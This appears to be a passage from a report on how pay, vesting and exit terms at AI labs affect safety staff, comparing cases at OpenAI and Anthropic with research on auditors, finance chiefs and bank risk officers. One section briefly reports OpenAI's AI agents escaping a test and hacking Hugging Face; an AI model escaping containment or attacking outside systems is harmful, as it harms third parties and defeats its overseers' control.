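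McCormick also refused to rely on the shareholders' approval. Tesla had called its negotiators independent without disclosing their ties to Musk, and had left out important facts about how the award came about. The voters had no personal interest in the award, but they lacked the information to judge how well the board had bargained for them.

Tesla held another vote on the same award in June 2024, again without counting the brothers' shares. By then its shareholders could read the court's findings, and about 72% of the votes supported the award. In December 2024 McCormick ruled that the new vote didn't change the outcome. She held that a company could not use a new vote to reverse a judgment after trial, and that a shareholder vote alone could not validate a deal with a controlling shareholder. She also found errors in what Tesla had told the voters.

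The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. The justices held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy, because doing so left Musk unpaid for six years of work and the court could not return both sides to where they had started. They gave Tesla $1 in nominal damages and cut the fees of Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to about $54 million. They left McCormick's finding of a breach in place without endorsing it, so the appeal didn't settle whether the 2018 process was fair.

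Tesla had meanwhile moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders voted on a new award for Musk, worth up to about $1 trillion if the company met very ambitious targets. This time Tesla counted the votes from Musk's own shares.

| Shareholder vote | Were Musk's shares counted? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 award | No | About 73% |
| 2024 vote on the same award | No | About 72% |
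| 2025 award | Yes | More than 75% |

Musk had about 15% of the votes in 2025. If 80% of all votes were cast, including all of his in favour, about 69% of the other votes cast would have supported the award. His shares probably increased the majority without deciding the result. In the hypothetical vote at Anthropic, the proposal passes because of the founders' votes, even though every outside shareholder opposes it.

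The legal position would differ too. Section 144, as amended in 2025, sets a minimum of a third of the votes for a controlling shareholder, so someone with 21.9% no longer counts as one. Founder LLC's 50.1% is well above that minimum.

The Tesla votes also show that a vote by disinterested shareholders does little to prevent product-linked pay. Most outside shareholders approved awards that paid Musk only if Tesla became far more valuable, because they would gain from the same growth. Investors in an AI lab could approve a similar award for a chief executive who also decides whether its models are safe to release. Excluding the chief executive's shares from the vote would prevent self-approval, but the award could still be another reason to avoid delaying a release.

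## Disputes and decisions over vesting, exit terms and retention awards

Shareholders may vote on a chief executive's options, but not on a safety evaluator's exit agreement, vesting schedule or bonus. Several decisions about such terms at OpenAI and Anthropic have become public since 2023, mostly because someone resigned, lost a job or leaked a document. These cases show what power labs have over their safety staff's pay. They can't show how often that power changes a safety judgement, because an evaluator who softened a finding to protect her shares would have no reason to tell anyone.

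### OpenAI's share sale and the staff letter, November 2023

In November 2023, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were planning a tender offer to buy some of the equity held by OpenAI's staff. Staff held this equity as units that paid a share of the company's profits. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in April, according to HRKatha (2023).

The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Thrive kept working on the deal, assuming Altman would return, but hadn't yet sent the money, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

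On 20 November staff sent the directors a letter calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from about 770 employees, and the total soon passed 700, according to Fortune (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman days earlier, also signed. According to another Fortune article (2023), the share sale was "as good as dead" without Altman.

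The board had the authority to decide, but the people pressing it to reverse course would also receive the money from the sale. Recusal couldn't have stopped them from pressuring it, because any employee is free to threaten to resign.

There is little evidence about why OpenAI employees signed the open letter after Altman's dismissal. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech adds that some staff felt pressure to sign and that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay. One employee doubted that Microsoft would also replace their lost equity. Both articles relay the same Business Insider reporting, which relied on anonymous employees. Staff could also have signed because they trusted Altman or thought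 the board had handled the dismissal badly.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four safety staff who apparently didn't sign: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May. Nobody has shown that any of them lost money or a job for refusing to sign. It would be hard to test whether larger holdings made people more likely to sign, because more than 90% of the staff signed.

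Altman returned within days, which allowed the sale to go ahead, according to Newsio (2023). OpenAI then gave employees an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell. The episode is good evidence that a lab's staff can stand to gain or lose a large sum from a board decision about who runs the company. It doesn't show that the board would have stuck to its decision to remove Altman if there had been no sale.

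### OpenAI's exit papers, May 2024

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the company's exit papers, which would have barred him from criticising it. He expected the refusal to cost him his vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported on 17 May that OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to accept lasting non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman confirmed the next day that such a provision existed. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Davies's *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports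 that he also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Vox then obtained documents that showed who had signed the terms.

| Document | Signed by | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, dated 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Gave the company very wide power over that equity |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, head of personnel | Required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
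| Non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Barred leavers from criticising OpenAI |

Business Insider India describes OpenAI's incorporation papers, and Gizmodo reports the other signatures. OpenAI gave some departing employees only a week to decide. According to Vox, as quoted by Hasnain, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

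The signatures prove that senior executives approved these documents, but not that Altman read every clause. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov filed it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. A court declaration carries more risk for its author than a social media post, but this is still one person's account.

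The executives benefited from the arrangement even if OpenAI never cancelled a unit, because former employees who feared losing their equity were less likely to criticise them. A recusal rule would not have covered this interest, just as it does not cover other uses of pay as leverage.

The terms also gave the company leverage over vested equity, which vesting is supposed to end. If Ines left her lab in month 24, she would ordinarily lose $480,000 in unvested options and keep $480,000 in vested ones. Under exit papers like OpenAI's, keeping the vested options would also depend on her silence. A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat against vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

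These terms mattered particularly for safety staff because many of them were leaving. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. People who resign over safety have strong reason to speak and are often the only ones who can describe what happened inside. Leike did speak, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

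OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. According to NBC Bay Area, it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose. The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. That exception could have covered some senior people who had negotiated their own terms.

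A former employee who keeps her units usually still needs access to a tender offer to sell them. In December 2024, OpenAI let "certain" former staff join a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, but it hasn't published the criteria for choosing them. About 400 current and former employees were due to sell at $210 a share, according to Goldman (2024), who cites one source with knowledge of the deal.

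### OpenAI's shrinking cliff, 2025

OpenAI's next known changes favoured its employees. It cut the vesting cliff for new hires from 12 months to six in April 2025 and removed it in December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the removal to staff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

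No report says who formally approved the policy or links it to safety. Competition for researchers is enough to explain it. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* notes that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue. The policy mainly benefited new employees, and executives who had already passed their own vesting cliffs gained nothing directly.

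The change still affects when a new evaluator can object without risking a large financial loss. Suppose Ines finds a serious problem in month 11. If she stays one more month, she passes her 12-month cliff and gains $240,000 on paper, while each later month brings only $20,000. She therefore has about 12 times as much to gain by staying silent in month 11 as in any later month. If the lab plans to release the model before month 12 and she waits for the cliff to object, her objection will come too late.

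The lab has a corresponding incentive to dismiss an evaluator before her grant starts to vest, since dismissing her in month 11 rather than a month later saves it a quarter of the grant. An evaluator who knows this may be more cautious as the vesting date approaches, even if nobody threatens her.

The table shows the paper gain Ines would lose on her options if the lab dismissed her, assuming the shares were worth $25 throughout.

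| Month of dismissal | 12-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $960,000 | $960,000 | $860,000 |
| 11 | $960,000 | $740,000 | $740,000 |
| 24 | $480,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |

Removing the cliff eliminates the sudden reward for staying quiet until a particular date and lets people who resign early keep something. But it reduces Ines's loss in month 11 by less than a quarter and makes no difference in month 24. Most of her incentive to stay comes from the rest of the four-year schedule. Her manager also keeps the same influence over her raises and future grants.

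### Awards to technical staff at OpenAI and Meta's offers

A lab that lets new hires vest sooner can use other payments to keep them. In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of the workforce. The recipients were researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, according to TechBriefly (2025). The most sought-after researchers were to get several million dollars each, and engineers an average of hundreds of thousands.

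Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees* reports that OpenAI planned to pay the awards quarterly over two years, and that recipients could choose cash, shares or a mix. A safety researcher awarded $4 million on those terms would receive $500,000 a quarter. If payments stopped when she left, as they normally would with a retention award, a dismissal after two quarters would cost her $3 million.

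The option to take cash gave safety researchers a version of what critics of equity pay had asked for, but their managers still had leverage over them. OpenAI hasn't said how many safety staff chose cash.

Altman announced the awards, but public reports don't say whether he, the board or a committee approved them, or how OpenAI chose the recipients within each team and set the amounts. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI To Award Million Dollar Bonuses To 1,000+ Staff* (2025) names only Altman. Most of the coverage relies on one report by The Verge, so the number of articles adds little corroboration. No evidence links anyone's award to their views on GPT-5, although the announcement came close to its launch.

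Including safety staff in the awards was probably better than leaving them out. If the awards had gone only to teams that improve models' capabilities, safety researchers would have had a financial reason to join those teams. But OpenAI hasn't published any safeguard for evaluators whose findings had annoyed the people who chose the recipients.

Telecomlive's *‘Scared’ of Mark Zuckerberg offers, OpenAI gives special one-time bonus* presents the awards as a response to Meta, which was recruiting researchers from its competitors that summer. Altman had claimed in June that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, disputed this, telling employees that offers that large were for a few senior roles and weren't simple signing bonuses. Both men were competing for the same people and had reasons to shape how the offers looked.

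Those offers were made to recruit outsiders, so they compare poorly with OpenAI's payments to people who stayed. Comparable evidence on Meta's retention awards to its own safety staff is lacking. Meta's recruiting may even have weakened OpenAI's leverage, since a researcher with a rival offer can object at less risk. Nusca writes that power has shifted, for now, to the most sought-after employees. An evaluator whose rarer skills are in testing models rather than training them may benefit less, and other labs might not want someone known for delaying launches.

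### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company, and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any stock vests. By leaving earlier, he gave up his equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

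If Coxon was on a four-year vesting schedule, two more months would have brought him an eighth of his first grant. The sixth month would also have fallen in November, when Anthropic listed its shares. He hasn't disclosed how much equity he gave up. He forfeited only what Anthropic's ordinary vesting terms required, and nobody has alleged that the company used his equity to pressure him.

He also worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on evaluations. He had done so for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, although he feared it might. His case shows that a vesting cliff can make people give up shares if they resign over safety, and that at least one person did so. Colleagues who shared his worries but stayed until their shares vested wouldn't appear in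 news reports.

Giving up the equity made Coxon's warning more credible to many people, but he kept his OpenAI stock. In November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him about this at a Stanford University event. According to NDTV, Coxon replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He said he would donate the stock if he thought that would change anything, and conceded that giving it up might help his arguments.

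His OpenAI stake doesn't clearly explain his warning. If his resignation had hurt only Anthropic, it might have helped OpenAI and raised the value of his shares. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a general slowdown would probably make his shares worth less. Under the exit terms OpenAI used before its 2024 promise, a former employee with vested units would have risked losing them by criticising the company as openly as he did.

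Coxon told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research. An evaluator deciding whether to resign has to weigh that possibility as well as the money. If she resigns, she no longer has a financial interest in future vesting, but she also loses access to the next model.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

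On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but the researchers believe it was punishing them for their safety work.

Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators, including METR. He and Balesni had also campaigned to keep models' written reasoning visible to people, because it can reveal when a model is misbehaving. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models with designs that would hide this reasoning. He discussed the proposal with a director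 and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

On 1 September The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

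The two sides agree on much of this sequence but disagree about what it means.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information | Safety advocacy and work with outside researchers |
| Signal messages | An unapproved channel, but not the only reason | Contact with Greenblatt was authorised, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
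| Confidential information | The three mishandled it | They never shared it outside the company |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason, although she opened one email by mistake and reported it |

The researchers say they received no written explanation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* says OpenAI also told reporters that the misconduct went beyond the researchers' work with the outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

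Some facts support each side. thezvi notes that before his dismissal Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. Open criticism alone had therefore not cost him his job. AI companies also have legitimate reasons to protect their model designs, and Anthropic likewise tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of the same safety measure together, without giving them a specific written charge. thezvi leans towards the researchers but accepts that legal and ethical reasons might prevent OpenAI from explaining itself.

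The case also resembles that of Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI at least told him which act had led to his dismissal.

It isn't clear who made the final decision in October. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but the head of safety may not have made the decision. The researchers later wrote to board members and several safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. No public account indicates whether that committee reviewed the dismissals beforehand.

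Anyone at OpenAI with equity had a financial interest in the outcome. A promise to avoid less transparent designs could make the company's models less competitive and its shares less valuable. But a leak of those designs could have the same effects, so the executives' financial interest is consistent with both accounts.

Neither the researchers nor OpenAI has disclosed how much unvested equity the three lost. Korbak and Balesni joined the company after co-leading a paper in 2025, so they had been there for at most 21 months. On a four-year schedule, more than half of their first grants would still have been unvested. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, who has long worked on safety at OpenAI, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million. But he had been there much longer than Korbak or Balesni, so his holding is a poor guide to theirs.

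OpenAI's earlier reforms would have protected the three former employees' vested equity but not their unvested equity. The company promised in 2024 not to cancel vested units, and it has since ended the vesting cliff, so even a recent hire keeps whatever has vested. The three have criticised OpenAI openly since leaving, and there are no reports that it has threatened their vested holdings. If they sought compensation for their unvested equity under SB 53, they would first have to show that the law protected the concerns they had raised.

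On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what information the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time.

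Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. This account is second-hand, and nobody has measured the effect. But even a justified dismissal can make objecting seem riskier. If the news from OpenAI led Marek to double his estimate of the added risk of dismissal, from 5 to 10 percentage points, his expected loss from that risk would double to $300,000.

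According to thezvi, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help someone like Marek distinguish a safety objection from a breach of confidentiality, and could reduce his fear of dismissal without changing his pay.

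## Studies of auditors, lawyers and risk officers paid by those they check

The disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic show how much money a lab can put at stake for its safety staff. To learn whether such stakes change people's findings, researchers have had to study gatekeepers in older professions, who are paid to check others' conduct and can object to it. Auditors, company lawyers and bank risk officers have faced versions of Ines's problem for decades, and regulators have written pay rules for two of the three.

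### The auditors' ban and the banks' separation rule

American listed companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* bars the firm, its "covered persons" and their immediate families from holding any direct investment in a client during the engagement, even a single share. Covered persons include the audit team, its superiors up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone who evaluates the lead partner or recommends that partner's pay. An auditor who owns shares in the client has to sell them or stay off the audit. If the firm breaks the rule, the client may have to pay another firm for a new audit.

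The SEC doesn't have to show that a shareholding changed an auditor's opinion. It reasoned in *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) that investors trust audited accounts less if they don't see the auditor as independent. SEC staff apply similar reasoning to debts in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, which says that an auditor owed large fees for a long time may appear to have a direct interest in the client's results. Deferred cash would also be a debt, so an evaluator like Marek would still have some interest in his lab's survival if it replaced his RSUs with $3 million payable over three years.

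Auditors are banned from owning shares in their clients, but the clients still pay them, which gives the clients some leverage. American law therefore makes a committee of independent directors, not the executives, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fee.

To follow the auditors' rule, a lab would have to pay Ines in cash, and her manager would have to sell his shares because he evaluates her. Everyone above him would have to sell theirs too. Anthropic's chief executive would have to sell about 245 million shares or give up his authority over risk decisions. Auditors also can't be employees of the client, so a lab that copied the whole system would need outsiders such as METR to do the evaluations.

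Bank regulators chose a milder rule, under which banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of regulators, included it in principles issued in 2009. EU law makes the rule binding and requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. American regulators issued similar guidance in 2010. Under these rules, a bank can base a risk officer's bonus on the quality of her risk assessments, but not on the profits of the trading desk she monitors.

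The officer may still own the bank's shares. EU law requires banks to pay many senior staff, including heads of control functions, at least half of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments. Owning shares creates less of a conflict at a bank with hundreds of businesses, because blocking one desk's trade will rarely move the share price. At a lab whose value depends on a few models, shares tie Ines's pay to the business that Ines oversees. The lab could comply with the wording of the bank rule by dropping launch bonuses for evaluators and having a board committee set the head of safety's pay, but it would also have to reduce their equity to achieve the rule's purpose.

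### Stock options and employees who might report fraud

Employees often know about false accounts before outsiders do, but exposing the fraud can make any stock options they hold worthless. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies use options to keep staff quiet. They compared companies accused of misreporting with control companies, and with the same companies in other years. The sample covered 663 companies sued over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017).

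Between the start of the violation and its discovery, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of their outstanding shares, against 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune reports a 14% increase during alleged misreporting, far less than the gap between those averages, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers.

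In a published discussion of the study, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called its evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. The pattern could have innocent explanations. A company with an inflated share price can recruit easily with options and may be growing fast. Its employees may stay quiet because they believe the good news. The researchers didn't assign options at random, so they couldn't rule these explanations out.

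Later work has not settled the question. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) summarises a study whose results suggest that outside monitors look more closely at a company's accounts when its ordinary employees receive large equity grants. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* considers the argument that employees who own shares should report fraud early to protect long-term value, which is also the usual defence of paying safety evaluators in equity. But it cites several studies that suggest the opposite, including an experiment with unrestricted stock by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018).

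For AI labs, the most useful part of this research concerns who decides on equity grants. If Call and colleagues are right, executives with something to hide can grant employees more equity so that they have more to lose by speaking up. This requires no threats, and an evaluator might see the grant as generosity.

### Pressure on finance chiefs and company lawyers

A finance chief is responsible for a company's accounts but, like a head of safety, works for its chief executive. A finance chief who helps falsify the accounts may want to raise the value of their own shares or may be giving in to the chief executive. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2010) compared companies whose manipulations came to light between 1982 and 2005 with control companies.

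Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies didn't have significantly different equity incentives from other finance chiefs, which suggests that greed wasn't their main motive. The chief executives of the same companies had significantly stronger incentives and more power than other chief executives. The manipulating companies had also replaced their finance chiefs more often in the three years before the manipulation, which suggests that finance chiefs could lose their jobs for refusing the chief executive. SEC enforcement documents more often described the chief executive as the organiser.

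The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the finance chiefs' equity had no effect, and high turnover can be a sign of a company already in trouble. Feng and colleagues assumed that the finance chiefs knew about the manipulation, and they acknowledged that some control companies may have had undetected frauds.

In research on milder conduct, the finance chief's own stake appears to matter more. Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010) found that the use of accounting estimates to flatter earnings followed the finance chief's equity incentives more closely than the chief executive's, though *CFO promotion based incentives and earnings management* describes the evidence on the two roles as mixed. Jiang and colleagues' finding and Feng and colleagues' could both be right. A personal stake may sway many small judgements that nobody has to order, while serious fraud usually takes pressure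 from above. Ines makes small judgements of this kind when she decides whether an ambiguous test result counts as a dangerous capability. Approving a model that has clearly failed its tests would be closer to what Feng and colleagues studied.

*Who Cooks the Books?*, from the Foster School of Business, suggests giving the board or its audit committee more say over the finance chief's evaluation, hiring and retention. It notes that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee, although this is difficult in practice. At a lab, the equivalent would be for the board's safety committee to evaluate the head of safety and approve any dismissal.

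Evidence on company lawyers also suggests that pay is a problem, but it's harder to interpret. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) studied general counsel, the senior lawyers who are supposed to keep their companies within the law. They treated general counsel as highly paid if they were among their company's best-paid executives, and found that companies with highly paid general counsel tended to have lower-quality reporting and more aggressive accounting.

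High pay may have made these lawyers reluctant to object. But a company with aggressive accounting also has good reason to pay more for an experienced lawyer, so the accounting could have led to the high pay instead. Other studies were more favorable to general counsel. Kwak and colleagues (2012) linked their involvement to more accurate forecasts by management, and Abernathy and colleagues (2019) linked it to lower audit fees. Because Hopkins and colleagues measured how much general counsel earned, their study provides little evidence on whether cash is safer than equity.

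### Risk officers at banks

At banks, by contrast, researchers have treated a risk officer's high pay as a sign of strong risk management. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed American bank groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk management every year on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

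On the worst 5% of its trading days in a year, the average bank's shares fell by an average of 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher went with a loss 5.4% to 13.2% smaller on such days the following year, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that would mean a loss of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans during the financial crisis that followed.

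The pay component excluded the risk officer's stock and options, so it measured relative rank and couldn't show whether equity made risk officers less careful. Much of it was also estimated, because banks disclose pay only for their top executives. The chief risk officer was among the top five in only about a fifth of the annual observations, and for most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-best-paid executive.

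They also warned that a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a stronger risk officer. Some of their evidence fits that explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and didn't strengthen it faster than other banks. The link between stronger risk management and lower risk remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes constant differences in culture. But a bank could still have changed its attitude to risk and its risk officer at the same time.

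The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better way to test whether risk committees and chief risk officers reduce bank risk. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, then compared banks just above and just below each threshold. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and the first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

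The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of risk officers in their banks, including some with other titles, such as chief credit officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested the effect of filling a post because the law requires it. Hines and Peters (2015), whose work they review, concluded that risk committees formed voluntarily were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and suggested that having one made executives feel free to take more risk.

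Whom a risk officer reports to may matter more than whether the post exists. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008. This agrees with the advice from Feng and colleagues about finance chiefs. An AI lab's naming of a Responsible Scaling Officer is weak evidence of restraint unless the officer has the standing to block a launch and reports to someone who isn't running that launch.

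### Experiments with auditors and hired advisers

Experiments can separate a biased person from one who happens to work at a badly run company more easily than field studies can, because the researcher decides who works for whom. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer to 139 auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor.

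In a case with an imaginary client, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was narrowly statistically significant, and years of experience had no effect. The auditors gained nothing by pleasing the client. They also had reason to be careful, since the consent form mentioned auditor bias and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

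The second experiment varied the agents' pay. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour, and a third group received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. After advising their clients, the agents valued the company in a report that only the experimenter saw. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

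Agents had every reason to make their private valuations accurate, yet those working for sellers still gave much higher figures than those working for buyers. A third experiment paid every agent a fixed $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. The table compares the agents' private valuations with their estimates of how much their role had influenced them.

| Agent's client | Average private valuation | Agents' own estimate of their bias |
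|---|---|---|
| Seller, second experiment | $17.6 million | $0.89 million too high |
| Buyer, second experiment | $9.8 million | $0.13 million too low |
| Seller, third experiment | $16.5 million | $1.14 million too high |
| Buyer, third experiment | $11.3 million | $0.61 million too low |

The agents knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had earlier called this process "moral seduction", in which professionals don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, asking Ines whether her shares influence her will reveal little, even if she answers honestly.

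The form of pay had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, which weakens the case that cash pay would make evaluators impartial. But each combination of pay and client had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny, since a performance-paid agent gained 50 cents from a $1 million change in price, whereas Ines would lose $108,000 if her lab's shares fell 10%.

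Pay did change what the agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. But two-thirds of the changes recommended by those hoping for business would have made the valuation even more favourable to the client. The number of criticisms an evaluator makes of a lab is therefore a poor test of independence. A better test is whether the criticisms make the lab's conclusion harder to defend.

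Closeness to the client had no significant effect either. Agents who never met their clients had an average bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could have arisen by chance. An evaluator who receives a cash salary and works far from the product team might still be biased towards the organisation that hired her.

### When disclosing a conflict helps

A lab could let evaluators keep their shares but require them to disclose those shares beside each finding. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with a game in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar. Their advisers, who could see the jar more clearly, sometimes earned more when the estimate was too high. Advisers with this incentive inflated their advice more when they had to disclose it. The estimators made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough, and did worse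 than estimators who hadn't been told about it.

Cain examined these shortcomings further in a dissertation. *Conflicts of Interest*, Ethical Systems' overview of the research, also warns that disclosure is often ineffective. One reason is that a number stays in people's minds even after they learn its source is biased. Another is that disclosure can make advisers feel free to exaggerate, since they have given fair warning.

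*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports new experiments that found the same effects and a partial remedy. People did better at discounting biased advice when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A board could apply this by reading its own evaluators' report alongside one from METR.

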